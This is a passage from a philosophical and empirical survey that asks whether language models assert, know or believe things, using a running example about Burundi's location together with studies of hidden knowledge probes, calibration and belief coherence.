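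Invented names are more of a problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts from which they could guess who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

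Perhaps some human's intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without such training could probably coin names as well.
- **The model's makers.** They might have built it only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if that made its names meaningless.
- **The user.** A randomly generated prompt might happen to contain the same request, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
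- **The reader.** If a reader's interpretation were enough, writing left by the wind would have meaning too. Cappelen and Dever avoid this by requiring that the interpretation give the reader knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn from it, and the frogs still wouldn't be speaking English.

If models have beliefs and intentions, the difficulty disappears, because GPT-4 can then name someone the way a person would. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models do have beliefs and intentions, at least in the undemanding sense interpretationists use.

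The evidence is not strong, because there are other ways to avoid the conclusion. One could say that invented names are an exception and mean nothing, a view with which Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy. Stone and Stojnić say that the description fixes the reference, whatever the speaker has in mind. They imagine a friend who plays the same game, is thinking of Paul Barras, and gives the facts about Robespierre by mistake. In their view, the friend's text is about Robespierre. That seems doubtful, because when the friend reveals that the answer was Barras, the other players will complain that the clues were wrong, and the clues were wrong only if they were about Barras. So intentions may matter a great deal for a new name, even if they matter little for an old one like "Burundi".

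### What it takes to assert something

Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted it, although the sentence has its usual meaning. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use this example to show that assertion requires more than uttering a meaningful sentence. There are three main accounts of what else it requires.

On the first account, to assert something is to express a **belief**. People can assert what they don't believe, so most versions require only that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve it. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" should be put in scare quotes, because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. To assert anything on this account, a chat system would therefore need beliefs and some control over whether it expresses them. Grice's conditions would also require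 it to have intentions about the hearer.

Others say that to assert something is to take on a **commitment** to defend the claim if someone challenges it and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* describes Robert Brandom's version, in which speakers can lose their entitlement to a claim when it conflicts with others they have made. Chat systems are good at behaving as though they had commitments. They give reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and take things back. But being committed requires more than printing "You're right, I was wrong about that." We expect someone who takes back a claim not to repeat it to the next person who asks, but a chat system may well repeat it unless its software has stored the correction.

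According to the third account, assertion is a practice with a **norm**, in the way that chess has rules. Philosophers disagree about whether one should assert only what one knows, what one believes, what one has good grounds for, or what is true. Whichever norm is right, it has to apply to the speaker. A slow clock shows the wrong time, but it doesn't break a rule about telling the truth. Some philosophers say that the norm applies only to those who understand it or commit themselves to it, which brings back the questions about understanding and intention.

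### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system must meet two requirements to be able to assert. Its output must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that the output is supposed to be true or informative, and others must be able to sanction the system when it gets things wrong.

A base model does not meet the descriptive function requirement, because its output is only supposed to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained further to give correct or well-supported answers may well meet it.

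Butlin and Viebahn think a current chatbot still fails the sanction requirement for assertion. Williams and Bayne explain that this requirement has three parts: the people who deal with the speaker must keep track of how credible it is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and human ratings during training may make a model sensitive to how credible it seems. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, since it would probably have to be conscious or care about something for that to be true.

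They support the last part with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to a record of its own errors, but no one would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

The thermometer example shows that responding to feedback isn't enough for assertion. It is less clear that the thermometer falls short because it has no interest in being believed, since it also has no beliefs, no language and no way to defend a reading. Someone who is leaving town tomorrow and doesn't care what people there think can still assert things today. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that such a person can at least be made worse off by losing people's trust. Their argument then depends largely on whether a system can have interests without being conscious,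 and they offer no theory of interests.

The philosopher Mahrad Almotahari also argues from what people and chatbots owe one another, but he focuses on respect. He says that cooperating in a conversation partly consists in a kind of respect, and that respect must be returned. If a chatbot were a cooperative partner, its users would owe it this respect. They owe it none, so Almotahari concludes that chatbots aren't cooperative partners and that current models can't assert anything. He thinks this also casts doubt on whether the models know what words mean.

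Someone who thinks that users may owe a chatbot some respect will reject his premise. The step from cooperation to assertion also needs support, since a hostile witness makes assertions while cooperating as little as possible. Perhaps even the witness has to cooperate enough to answer the question. But if that much cooperation is enough for assertion, a chatbot seems to cooperate that much too, and it is less obvious that users would owe it anything for doing so.

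### Who answers for what a chatbot says

If the chatbot isn't making the assertion, perhaps someone else is. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who in 2013 compared machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter makes the request, but her father is responsible for it. Nickel thought that either people or companies are responsible for a machine's speech, or nobody is.

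The idea of assertion by proxy fits some cases well. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department stands behind. Similarly, a user who has a chatbot draft a letter and then signs it has made the claims in it. But when Alice asks a general chatbot about Rwanda, it's hard to say whose claim the answer is. It can't be hers, because she is the one asking. No one at the company has seen the answer, and a company that tells users to check everything has not endorsed it. The company may have to pay for any harm the answer causes, as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, but that doesn't mean the company asserted anything.

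Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma for treating a chatbot as a proxy. Some proxies only read out a script, and the assertion belongs entirely to whoever wrote it. A chatbot of this kind would be no different from a talking clock. Other proxies, such as spokesmen, decide for themselves how to put their employer's view. But a spokesman makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, so a chatbot of this kind would need whatever abilities assertion requires.

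Fintan Mallory proposes that users engage in **make-believe**, treating a chatbot as a character who asserts things. Within the game it does assert them, just as a cardboard box can be a fire engine in a children's game without being able to put out fires. This explains why talking to a chatbot feels like conversation, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have beliefs. Mallory accepts that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot really is closer to being a speaker than a calculator is. They seem right, because a chatbot can answer a challenge to what it printed, and the user doesn't have to imagine the answer.

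Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call **proto-assertion**. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She may only partly understand the word, she knows little about other people's minds, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne think she is on the way to asserting, as a child taking a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking. In their view, chatbots are also in between, but with a different mix of abilities. They follow the norms of assertion better than toddlers do, and they may have partial understanding, much as a blind person can partly grasp what "red" means.

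Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can come in degrees, since one can't half make a bet. That is a good objection for betting, where money either changes hands or doesn't, but a weaker one for assertion, which children do seem to learn gradually. A more serious worry is that the view counts too many things as proto-asserters. Williams and Bayne themselves ask whether the thermometer with the button is one, since it meets two of the three conditions on sanction. One can answer that it has hardly any of the other features, but then the useful question about any system is which features it has, and calling it a "proto-asserter" doesn't answer that.

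### "Burundi" under each account

BOT is only a language model with a hidden prompt, so it does worse on some of these accounts than a current chat system would.

| Account | BOT's answer "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda" |
|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Has no meaning, and so is neither true nor false. Alice reads it as English and learns something. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | True, if BOT belongs to the community that uses "Burundi" for Burundi. |
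| Cappelen and Dever (2021) | True, if Burundi is the main source of what the model associates with the name. |
| Stone and Stojnić | A true English sentence, whether or not BOT asserts it. |
| Lederman and Mahowald | True, with a meaning that may come entirely from the training text. |
| Belief | An assertion only if BOT can believe or disbelieve it. |
| Commitment | An assertion only if BOT is answerable for it. A prompt to defend it would not be enough. |
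| Butlin and Viebahn | Not an assertion. BOT has had no training for correctness, and it loses nothing if Alice stops trusting it. |
| Almotahari | Not an assertion, because BOT is not a partner to whom Alice owes respect. |
| Proxy | An assertion by BOT's owner, if the owner stands behind its answers. |
| Make-believe | An assertion in a game that Alice is playing. |
| Proto-assertion | At most a faint case. A chat system with training for accuracy would be a clearer one. |

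Suppose BOT had printed "Tanzania" instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to deny that its answer was false, but could say it is false when someone reads it as English. That is enough to mark a model's answers right or wrong, so a researcher can test a model's accuracy without first deciding whether it asserts anything.

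## What it takes for a model to know something

A researcher who finds that a model's answers are mostly right will often say that the model knows the subject. The remark could mean any of three things:

- **Storage:** the model contains the information, as an encyclopedia does.
- **Reliable answering:** the model gives the right answer when someone asks, however they put the question.
- **Supported true belief:** the model believes something true and has the right kind of support for it. This is roughly what people mean when they say that Bob knows where Burundi is.

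Storing information, responding correctly, and knowing or believing something don't always occur together. An encyclopedia stores facts but can't answer a question. An actor who has memorised his lines in a language he doesn't speak can answer the other characters perfectly without believing what he says. A pupil who panics in an exam may know the answer but fail to give it.

"Encodes" is a safer word than "knows" for describing what a model stores. Only true things can be known, but a model can store the false claim that Tanzania is south of Rwanda as easily as the true one. "Encodes" covers both cases and implies nothing about belief. Some researchers use the term "factual associations" for learned links between a subject, such as Rwanda, and an attribute, such as its southern neighbour. A factual association can be false, because "factual" here describes the type of claim.

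When researchers say that a model knows something, they usually mean that it meets a weak standard of reliable answering. According to *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), most studies of what models know follow a procedure from 2019. Researchers take true statements from a database, blank out a word in each, and say that the model knows the fact if it fills the blank correctly once. The same researchers often describe their results as knowledge "encoded" or "contained" in the model, which suggests that it is stored there.

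### The conditions for knowledge

A traditional view in philosophy is that a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have some justification for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that this is not enough, because a person can meet all three conditions by luck. For example, John sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, but there is also a sheep in the field that he can't see. John has a justified true belief that there is a sheep in the field, but he doesn't know it. Philosophers have responded by adding a condition against luck, or by replacing justification with something stronger.

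BOT's answer "Burundi" meets the **truth** condition, at least if its words have their usual meaning.

**Belief** is harder. Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a claim when it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives, for example 90% for "Burundi" and 6% for "Tanzania". They stipulate this definition, and literal belief may require more. They also consider a stricter version, based on Crispin Sartwell's view that a belief must fit into a system of beliefs. Under this version, the model must also believe whatever follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it.

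Fierro and colleagues applied the stricter standard to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. It said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. They conclude that by this standard the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. That seems harsh, because people also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and no one believes everything that follows from what they believe. When asked to explain step by step, the model said that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features.

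Fierro and colleagues accept that explanation as a **justification** because its steps are correct. They would also accept tracing an answer to training text that clearly states it. But a model can print a good explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. On a reliability account, BOT doesn't need to explain its answer, as long as the process that produced it usually produces true answers. BOT could pass this test on questions about which countries border each other but fail it on questions about who minor novelists married.

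A correct answer can still be **lucky**. If the model gives "Burundi" a probability of only 30% and the software draws it, BOT was right by chance. Or the model might say "Burundi" whenever a question mentions a small African country. Researchers can check for this by deleting "Rwanda" from the question and seeing whether the answer changes. A case closer to Gettier's would be a model that learned the answer from a novel whose author made up the geography and happened to get it right. This is unlikely for Burundi, because thousands of independent documents give its location correctly, but more likely for an obscure fact.

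Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The most popular definition was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the knower aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. Among the philosophers, 62% accepted this definition, as did 57% of the computer scientists. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models know anything now, and 54% thought that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% thought that they do and 31% thought that they don't. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory, including 55% of the computer scientists.

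### Questions reworded and reversed

A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It would pass the 2019 test on the first wording, even though it can't reliably give the right answer.

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may compare how plausible the phrases are given the text it has seen, which works less well for rarer phrases. This is a single pair of questions put to a model from 2023, but it shows why ten correct answers to one wording are weak evidence of a general ability.

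Another test is to reverse the question. If BOT can say which country is south of Rwanda, it should be able to say which country is north of Burundi. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies two things that affect whether models can recall facts they encode: the direction of the question and how popular the fact is.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that such a failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation of the failure. If a student does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that he memorised the answers. But models have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often say "two", although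 they know the story is about Noah.

This is a good defence of the claim that a model has some underlying competence. It doesn't do much to show that the model answers reliably, because a model that gets the answer wrong whenever someone rewords the question is unreliable whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more for whether the model still encodes the fact.

### Answers a model encodes but does not give

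Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much models encode without expressing it. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and the model's score, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

The ranking can use the model's output, such as the probability that it would generate each answer or that it would respond "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can instead use a probe on the model's internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when the probe ranks answers better than any measure based on output.

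One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
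| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. Ranking the answers by how likely the model is to generate them puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives a K of 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although the model would usually answer "BMW".

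The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them. The probe did better than the best measure based on output for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

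Gekhman and colleagues say that in these cases the model "perfectly knows" the answer. It would be safer to say that the model encodes something that separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The probe ranked the answers after the researchers had trained it on other questions, and nothing shows that the model itself could use the same information. Their definition also covers every way of wording a question, but they tested only one wording of each to reduce computation.

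The hidden information had limited practical use. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

Larger models show a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models reason first, this falls to 11–12%. But *LUMOS* (2026) finds that the gap between what models encode and what they express narrows as models get larger, and in one comparison a model with 32 billion parameters scored higher on expressed answers than on the internal measure. These findings may be compatible. If a large model encodes nearly all the facts tested, most of its remaining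 errors will be failures of recall, even if such failures are rarer than in smaller models.

### Calibration in ten answers

Alice would also like to know when BOT is likely to be wrong. A system can help with this if its confidence matches how often it is right, which is called calibration. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
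|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The model's average confidence is 75%, but only 60% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is the calibration error, which here is 15 points.

A second model gets six out of ten answers right and reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but Alice can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the missing property sensitivity, which means being more confident when right than when wrong.

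A common measure of sensitivity, the AUROC, compares the model's confidence in every right answer with its confidence in every wrong one. The first model has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. The second model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

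### Whether models can predict which questions they will get right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) started much of the work on this. It found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, though replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened their calibration. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and they did this better when given several of their other attempts.

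They then tested whether a model could predict, before answering a question, how likely it was to be right. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions the largest model scored an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing passages from stories. On new kinds of task its confidence was often poorly calibrated, usually because it was too low.

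Kadavath and colleagues recognized that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, not whether it could answer the question. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. So the predictions reflected some self-knowledge, but apparently not much.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested the same worry on 20 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and looked at cases where one model said yes and another said no. The model that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared once they allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in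 how readily they said yes. Claude's judgement of whether it could answer predicted Gemini's success about as well as its own. Models seemed to know more about their own abilities in mathematics only because those trained to reason were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

A model's stated confidence can also vary a great deal between tasks. In a small exploratory study, *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence was moderately related to its accuracy on one set of questions, where it gave a confidence of just 10 to its answer about the number of New York subway stations. On a different set of twelve factual items, it gave 95 or 100 every time, whether it was right or wrong.

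In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. In another experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the jobs, the right proportion, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

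Models' internal activations seem to be more informative than their self-reports. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had processed a question but before it began to answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted whether a model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and they did so better than the model's stated confidence.

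It is less clear what such predictions track. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. But on topics far from the training questions, the predictions followed how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

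They measure consistency as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities (how spread out they are) and M is the number of options. If BOT gives Burundi, Tanzania, Uganda and Congo 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, its consistency is about 0.70. If we swap the figures for Burundi and Tanzania, consistency stays at 0.70, but the probability of the right answer, Burundi, falls from 90% to 6%. A system that relies on consistency to detect its mistakes will miss the ones it makes every time.

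Accurately predicting whether a model will answer correctly also does not show that the model can recognise its own error afterwards. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that its probe measures whether the model can produce a correct answer, not whether the model recognises that the answer it gives is false.

Poor self-prediction doesn't show that a model knows nothing. A quiz contestant can be sure she has forgotten a capital city and then remember it a moment later. But Alice has less reason to rely on a model if she can't use its self-predictions to decide which answers to check.

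### Whether reliable ability is enough

Yildirim and Paul propose that models have **instrumental knowledge**, the ability to respond well to a wide enough range of prompts. They contrast it with **worldly knowledge**, which people have when they use a mental model whose structure matches the relevant part of the world. For example, a person can work out from how objects move that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box on a ball, so her answer doesn't depend on whether the question says "ball" or "sphere".

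Yildirim and Paul think that a language model could acquire some worldly knowledge, because one efficient way to predict text is to model whatever the text is about. Their best example is a small model that other researchers trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of every piece from the model's activations, and when they altered the board represented there, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello is much simpler than the real world, and the model had over a million training examples. In 2023, Yildirim and Paul had weaker evidence for ordinary language models. In one study, the similarities between colours in models' representations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive.

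Some people would say that none of this is knowledge, because a language model has no notion of truth. Training rewards likely text, and, as Shanahan argues, a bare model can't check its answer against the world. The popular definition of knowledge in terms of intellectual virtue supports them, since it requires the knower to reach the truth by aiming at it. But this definition seems too demanding, because a dog with no notion of truth can know where its water is, even though it is probably aiming to get a drink rather than to reach the truth.

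A weaker requirement is that the answer depends on the facts in some way. BOT's answer does, because if Burundi were somewhere else, people would have written something different and training would have produced a different answer. Bob probably also learned where Burundi is from what other people said or wrote. Unlike Bob, a bare model won't notice if the facts change later, but someone who learned where Burundi is and then spent ten years on a desert island would still know where it is.

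On the other hand, reliable ability doesn't seem to be all there is to knowing. A pocket calculator is more reliable at multiplication than any person, but few people would say that it knows that 7 × 8 = 56. We can define a sense of "know" in which it does, such as instrumental knowledge, which is useful for describing what a system can do. But the calculator seems to lack ordinary knowledge because it doesn't believe anything. If BOT has no beliefs either, it won't know where Burundi is in the sense that Bob does, however accurate it becomes.

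## Whether a model's behaviour shows beliefs

Few people would say that a pocket calculator believes its answers, partly because it only displays them. Someone who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda does much more than state it. He says "Rwanda" when asked what lies north of Burundi, he takes the southern road out of Kigali to get to Burundi, and he is surprised by a map that shows Tanzania in Burundi's place. A chat system can give the matching answers and plan the journey. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for belief.

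### What each theory would accept as evidence

Interpretationists think a model's behaviour could show that it has beliefs. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version of this view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational.

If a thing had beliefs whenever we could predict its behaviour by supposing that it did, thermometers would have beliefs. We can predict a thermometer perfectly by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to tell us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report that interpretationists such as Dennett also require talk of beliefs to explain the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. The thermometer fails this test because the expansion of mercury explains its readings just as well. A chat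 system does better on it, since nobody can work out its next reply by reading through its weights.

**Dispositionalists** think that believing something is being disposed to behave in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if this and your other beliefs were true. Someone with this belief drives south from Kigali if they want to reach Burundi and north if they want to avoid it. To judge whether a language model believes something, a dispositionalist would therefore want to know what it would do in many situations, including some that never arise.

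Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the surprise at the map, as part of belief. On this view, a system that behaved exactly as a believer would but felt nothing would be a borderline case of a believer, and no test of behaviour could show that it was more than that.

**Representationalists** think a belief is an internal state. Jerry Fodor required that the state can be true or false, has effects, and mostly works the way everyday psychology leads us to expect. On this view, behaviour is only a sign of belief, because two systems could behave identically while only one of them had the right internal state.

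Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI agents meet nearly all of these standards. Their main example is a group of agents that other researchers built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. Software passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes the agent's plan for the day. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident of the town and asked each one what activities they would like. Those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. The sentences in the file are also true or false and affect what the agent does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent satisfies Fodor's conditions too.

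The argument works only if those sentences mean something, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that any the model wrote are meaningless. The argument is also stronger for the agent than for the model inside it, because without the file the model has no record of the party. BOT has no such file, so a representationalist would have to look for its belief about Burundi in the model's activations.

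### Incoherence, training history and simpler explanations

A model that says "Burundi" when Alice asks one way and "Tanzania" when she asks another doesn't seem to believe either. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, as they do about abilities, that such a failure may have another explanation, and they compare more of the models' mistakes with human ones. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". Models correctly answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some give the same answer when the riddle is changed so that the mother died. Similarly, people who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember that it also contained "sleep", but nobody concludes from this that they have no memory.

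We can't say which failures count against a model having beliefs until we know what belief involves. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of believing, a model without feelings has no beliefs, however coherent it is. But the discomfort may merely accompany belief in humans.

These replies show that an isolated failure proves little, but they help less if failures are widespread. A dispositionalist can say that something stopped the model from showing its belief, just as packing foam stops a fragile glass from breaking, but this defence works only if something did interfere. If the answer changes with every rewording, it's hard to see what disposition the model has. The dispositionalist case for belief therefore depends heavily on how coherent models are.

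Another argument appeals to the model's training history. In 2021, Bender and others argued that a language model can't base its text on a representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Like Andreas, Grzankowski and colleagues think a model might still learn to represent people's states of mind, especially when developers train it on human preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young for us to know which histories a mind requires. This last point mostly shifts the burden of proof, but anyone who thinks belief requires a certain history should explain what is wrong with learning from text.

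The last argument is that we don't need to attribute a belief to BOT if we can give a **simpler explanation** of its answer, based on its training and next-token prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. They may not compete, because explaining Bob's answer by what his nerve cells did wouldn't show that he had no belief. The simpler explanation isn't clearly better either, because we can't work out which answer to expect just from knowing that BOT predicts the next token, but we can if we attribute a belief to it.

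They accept that this kind of argument can succeed against claims that models have other mental states. The training text contains so many descriptions of people's experiences that these plausibly explain why a model reports having experiences, whether or not the model has any.

A sceptic about belief can improve the argument by proposing a specific, testable alternative, such as that the model only matches each question to similar ones in its training text. If so, it should do badly on questions unlike any it has seen. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that it is hard to say how different a question has to be, since one that only changes the names in a familiar puzzle is not really new.

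Their own view, "modest inflationism", is that people's readiness to talk about models' beliefs is some evidence about what "belief" means, though other evidence could outweigh it. They suggest models may have a thin kind of belief, which they call F-belief after Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state with the right content and effects, but perhaps without the self-awareness or emotion that accompanies human belief. They consider F-belief a genuine mental state, but a sceptic will ask why meeting Fodor's conditions is enough to make something mental. People may also be using "belief" only as shorthand when they talk about models, as they do with the phone.

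### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to measure how coherent models are. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that same degree should affect everything it says and chooses on the subject. An observer who has seen some of its answers should then be able to estimate the degree of belief and predict its other answers.

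They used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

- **Kidney disease:** the model reads the profile of a real patient and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** in this party game, most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads what one of the innocent players could see and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
- **Social science:** the model reads about two conditions in a survey experiment and judges whether the average result was higher in the first.

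They asked for 16 outputs for every case. One was a numerical probability, two were choices from five options, such as "somewhat likely", and 13 were decisions between two options. One of those 13 was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 put the choice in three different ways that should lead to the same decision.

For example, the instructions might say to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. They might instead say that missing a real case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Or they might offer a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. Screening costs less on average than not screening when 1 − p is less than 2p, which is again when p is above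 one third. So a model that tries to get the best average result should decide the same way each time:

| Framing | Patient with a 25% chance of disease | Patient with a 40% chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 33.3% | Below it, so don't screen | Above it, so screen |
| Missed case costs 2, needless screening costs 1 | Screening costs 0.75, not screening 0.50: don't screen | Screening costs 0.60, not screening 0.80: screen |
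| Win 2 or lose 1 | Average loss of 0.25: decline | Average gain of 0.20: accept |

Smolin and Wilder repeated this with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, changing the costs and the bets to match.

They write z for the model's degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that they infer from its answers. For each decision between two options they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model says yes, for instance to screening or to the bet, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes when the model's degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. In the formula, the log odds of a yes rise in a straight line with the log odds of z. β is the slope of the line, and α shifts the point at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

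Suppose that this point is at one third. If β is 1, the model says yes 40% of the time when z is 0.25 and 57% of the time when z is 0.40, so its belief has only a weak effect. If β is 10, the figures are 2% and 95%, and the model is close to following a strict rule. (These values of β are invented.)

Smolin and Wilder kept the formula simple because a complicated enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. They also required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely, and tied z to the probabilities that the model reports, to put it on the same scale. When they tried a more flexible formula, and then a version with two hidden numbers for each case, the predictions hardly improved.

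They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. After fitting the formula on some of the cases, they turned to new ones, estimated z from the three answers about probability, and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers correctly, where guessing would get half, and they accounted for 60–90% of the variation. The results were much worse for the weak models. (Smolin and Wilder dropped any case with an unreadable answer, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant losing 37% of the Werewolf cases.)

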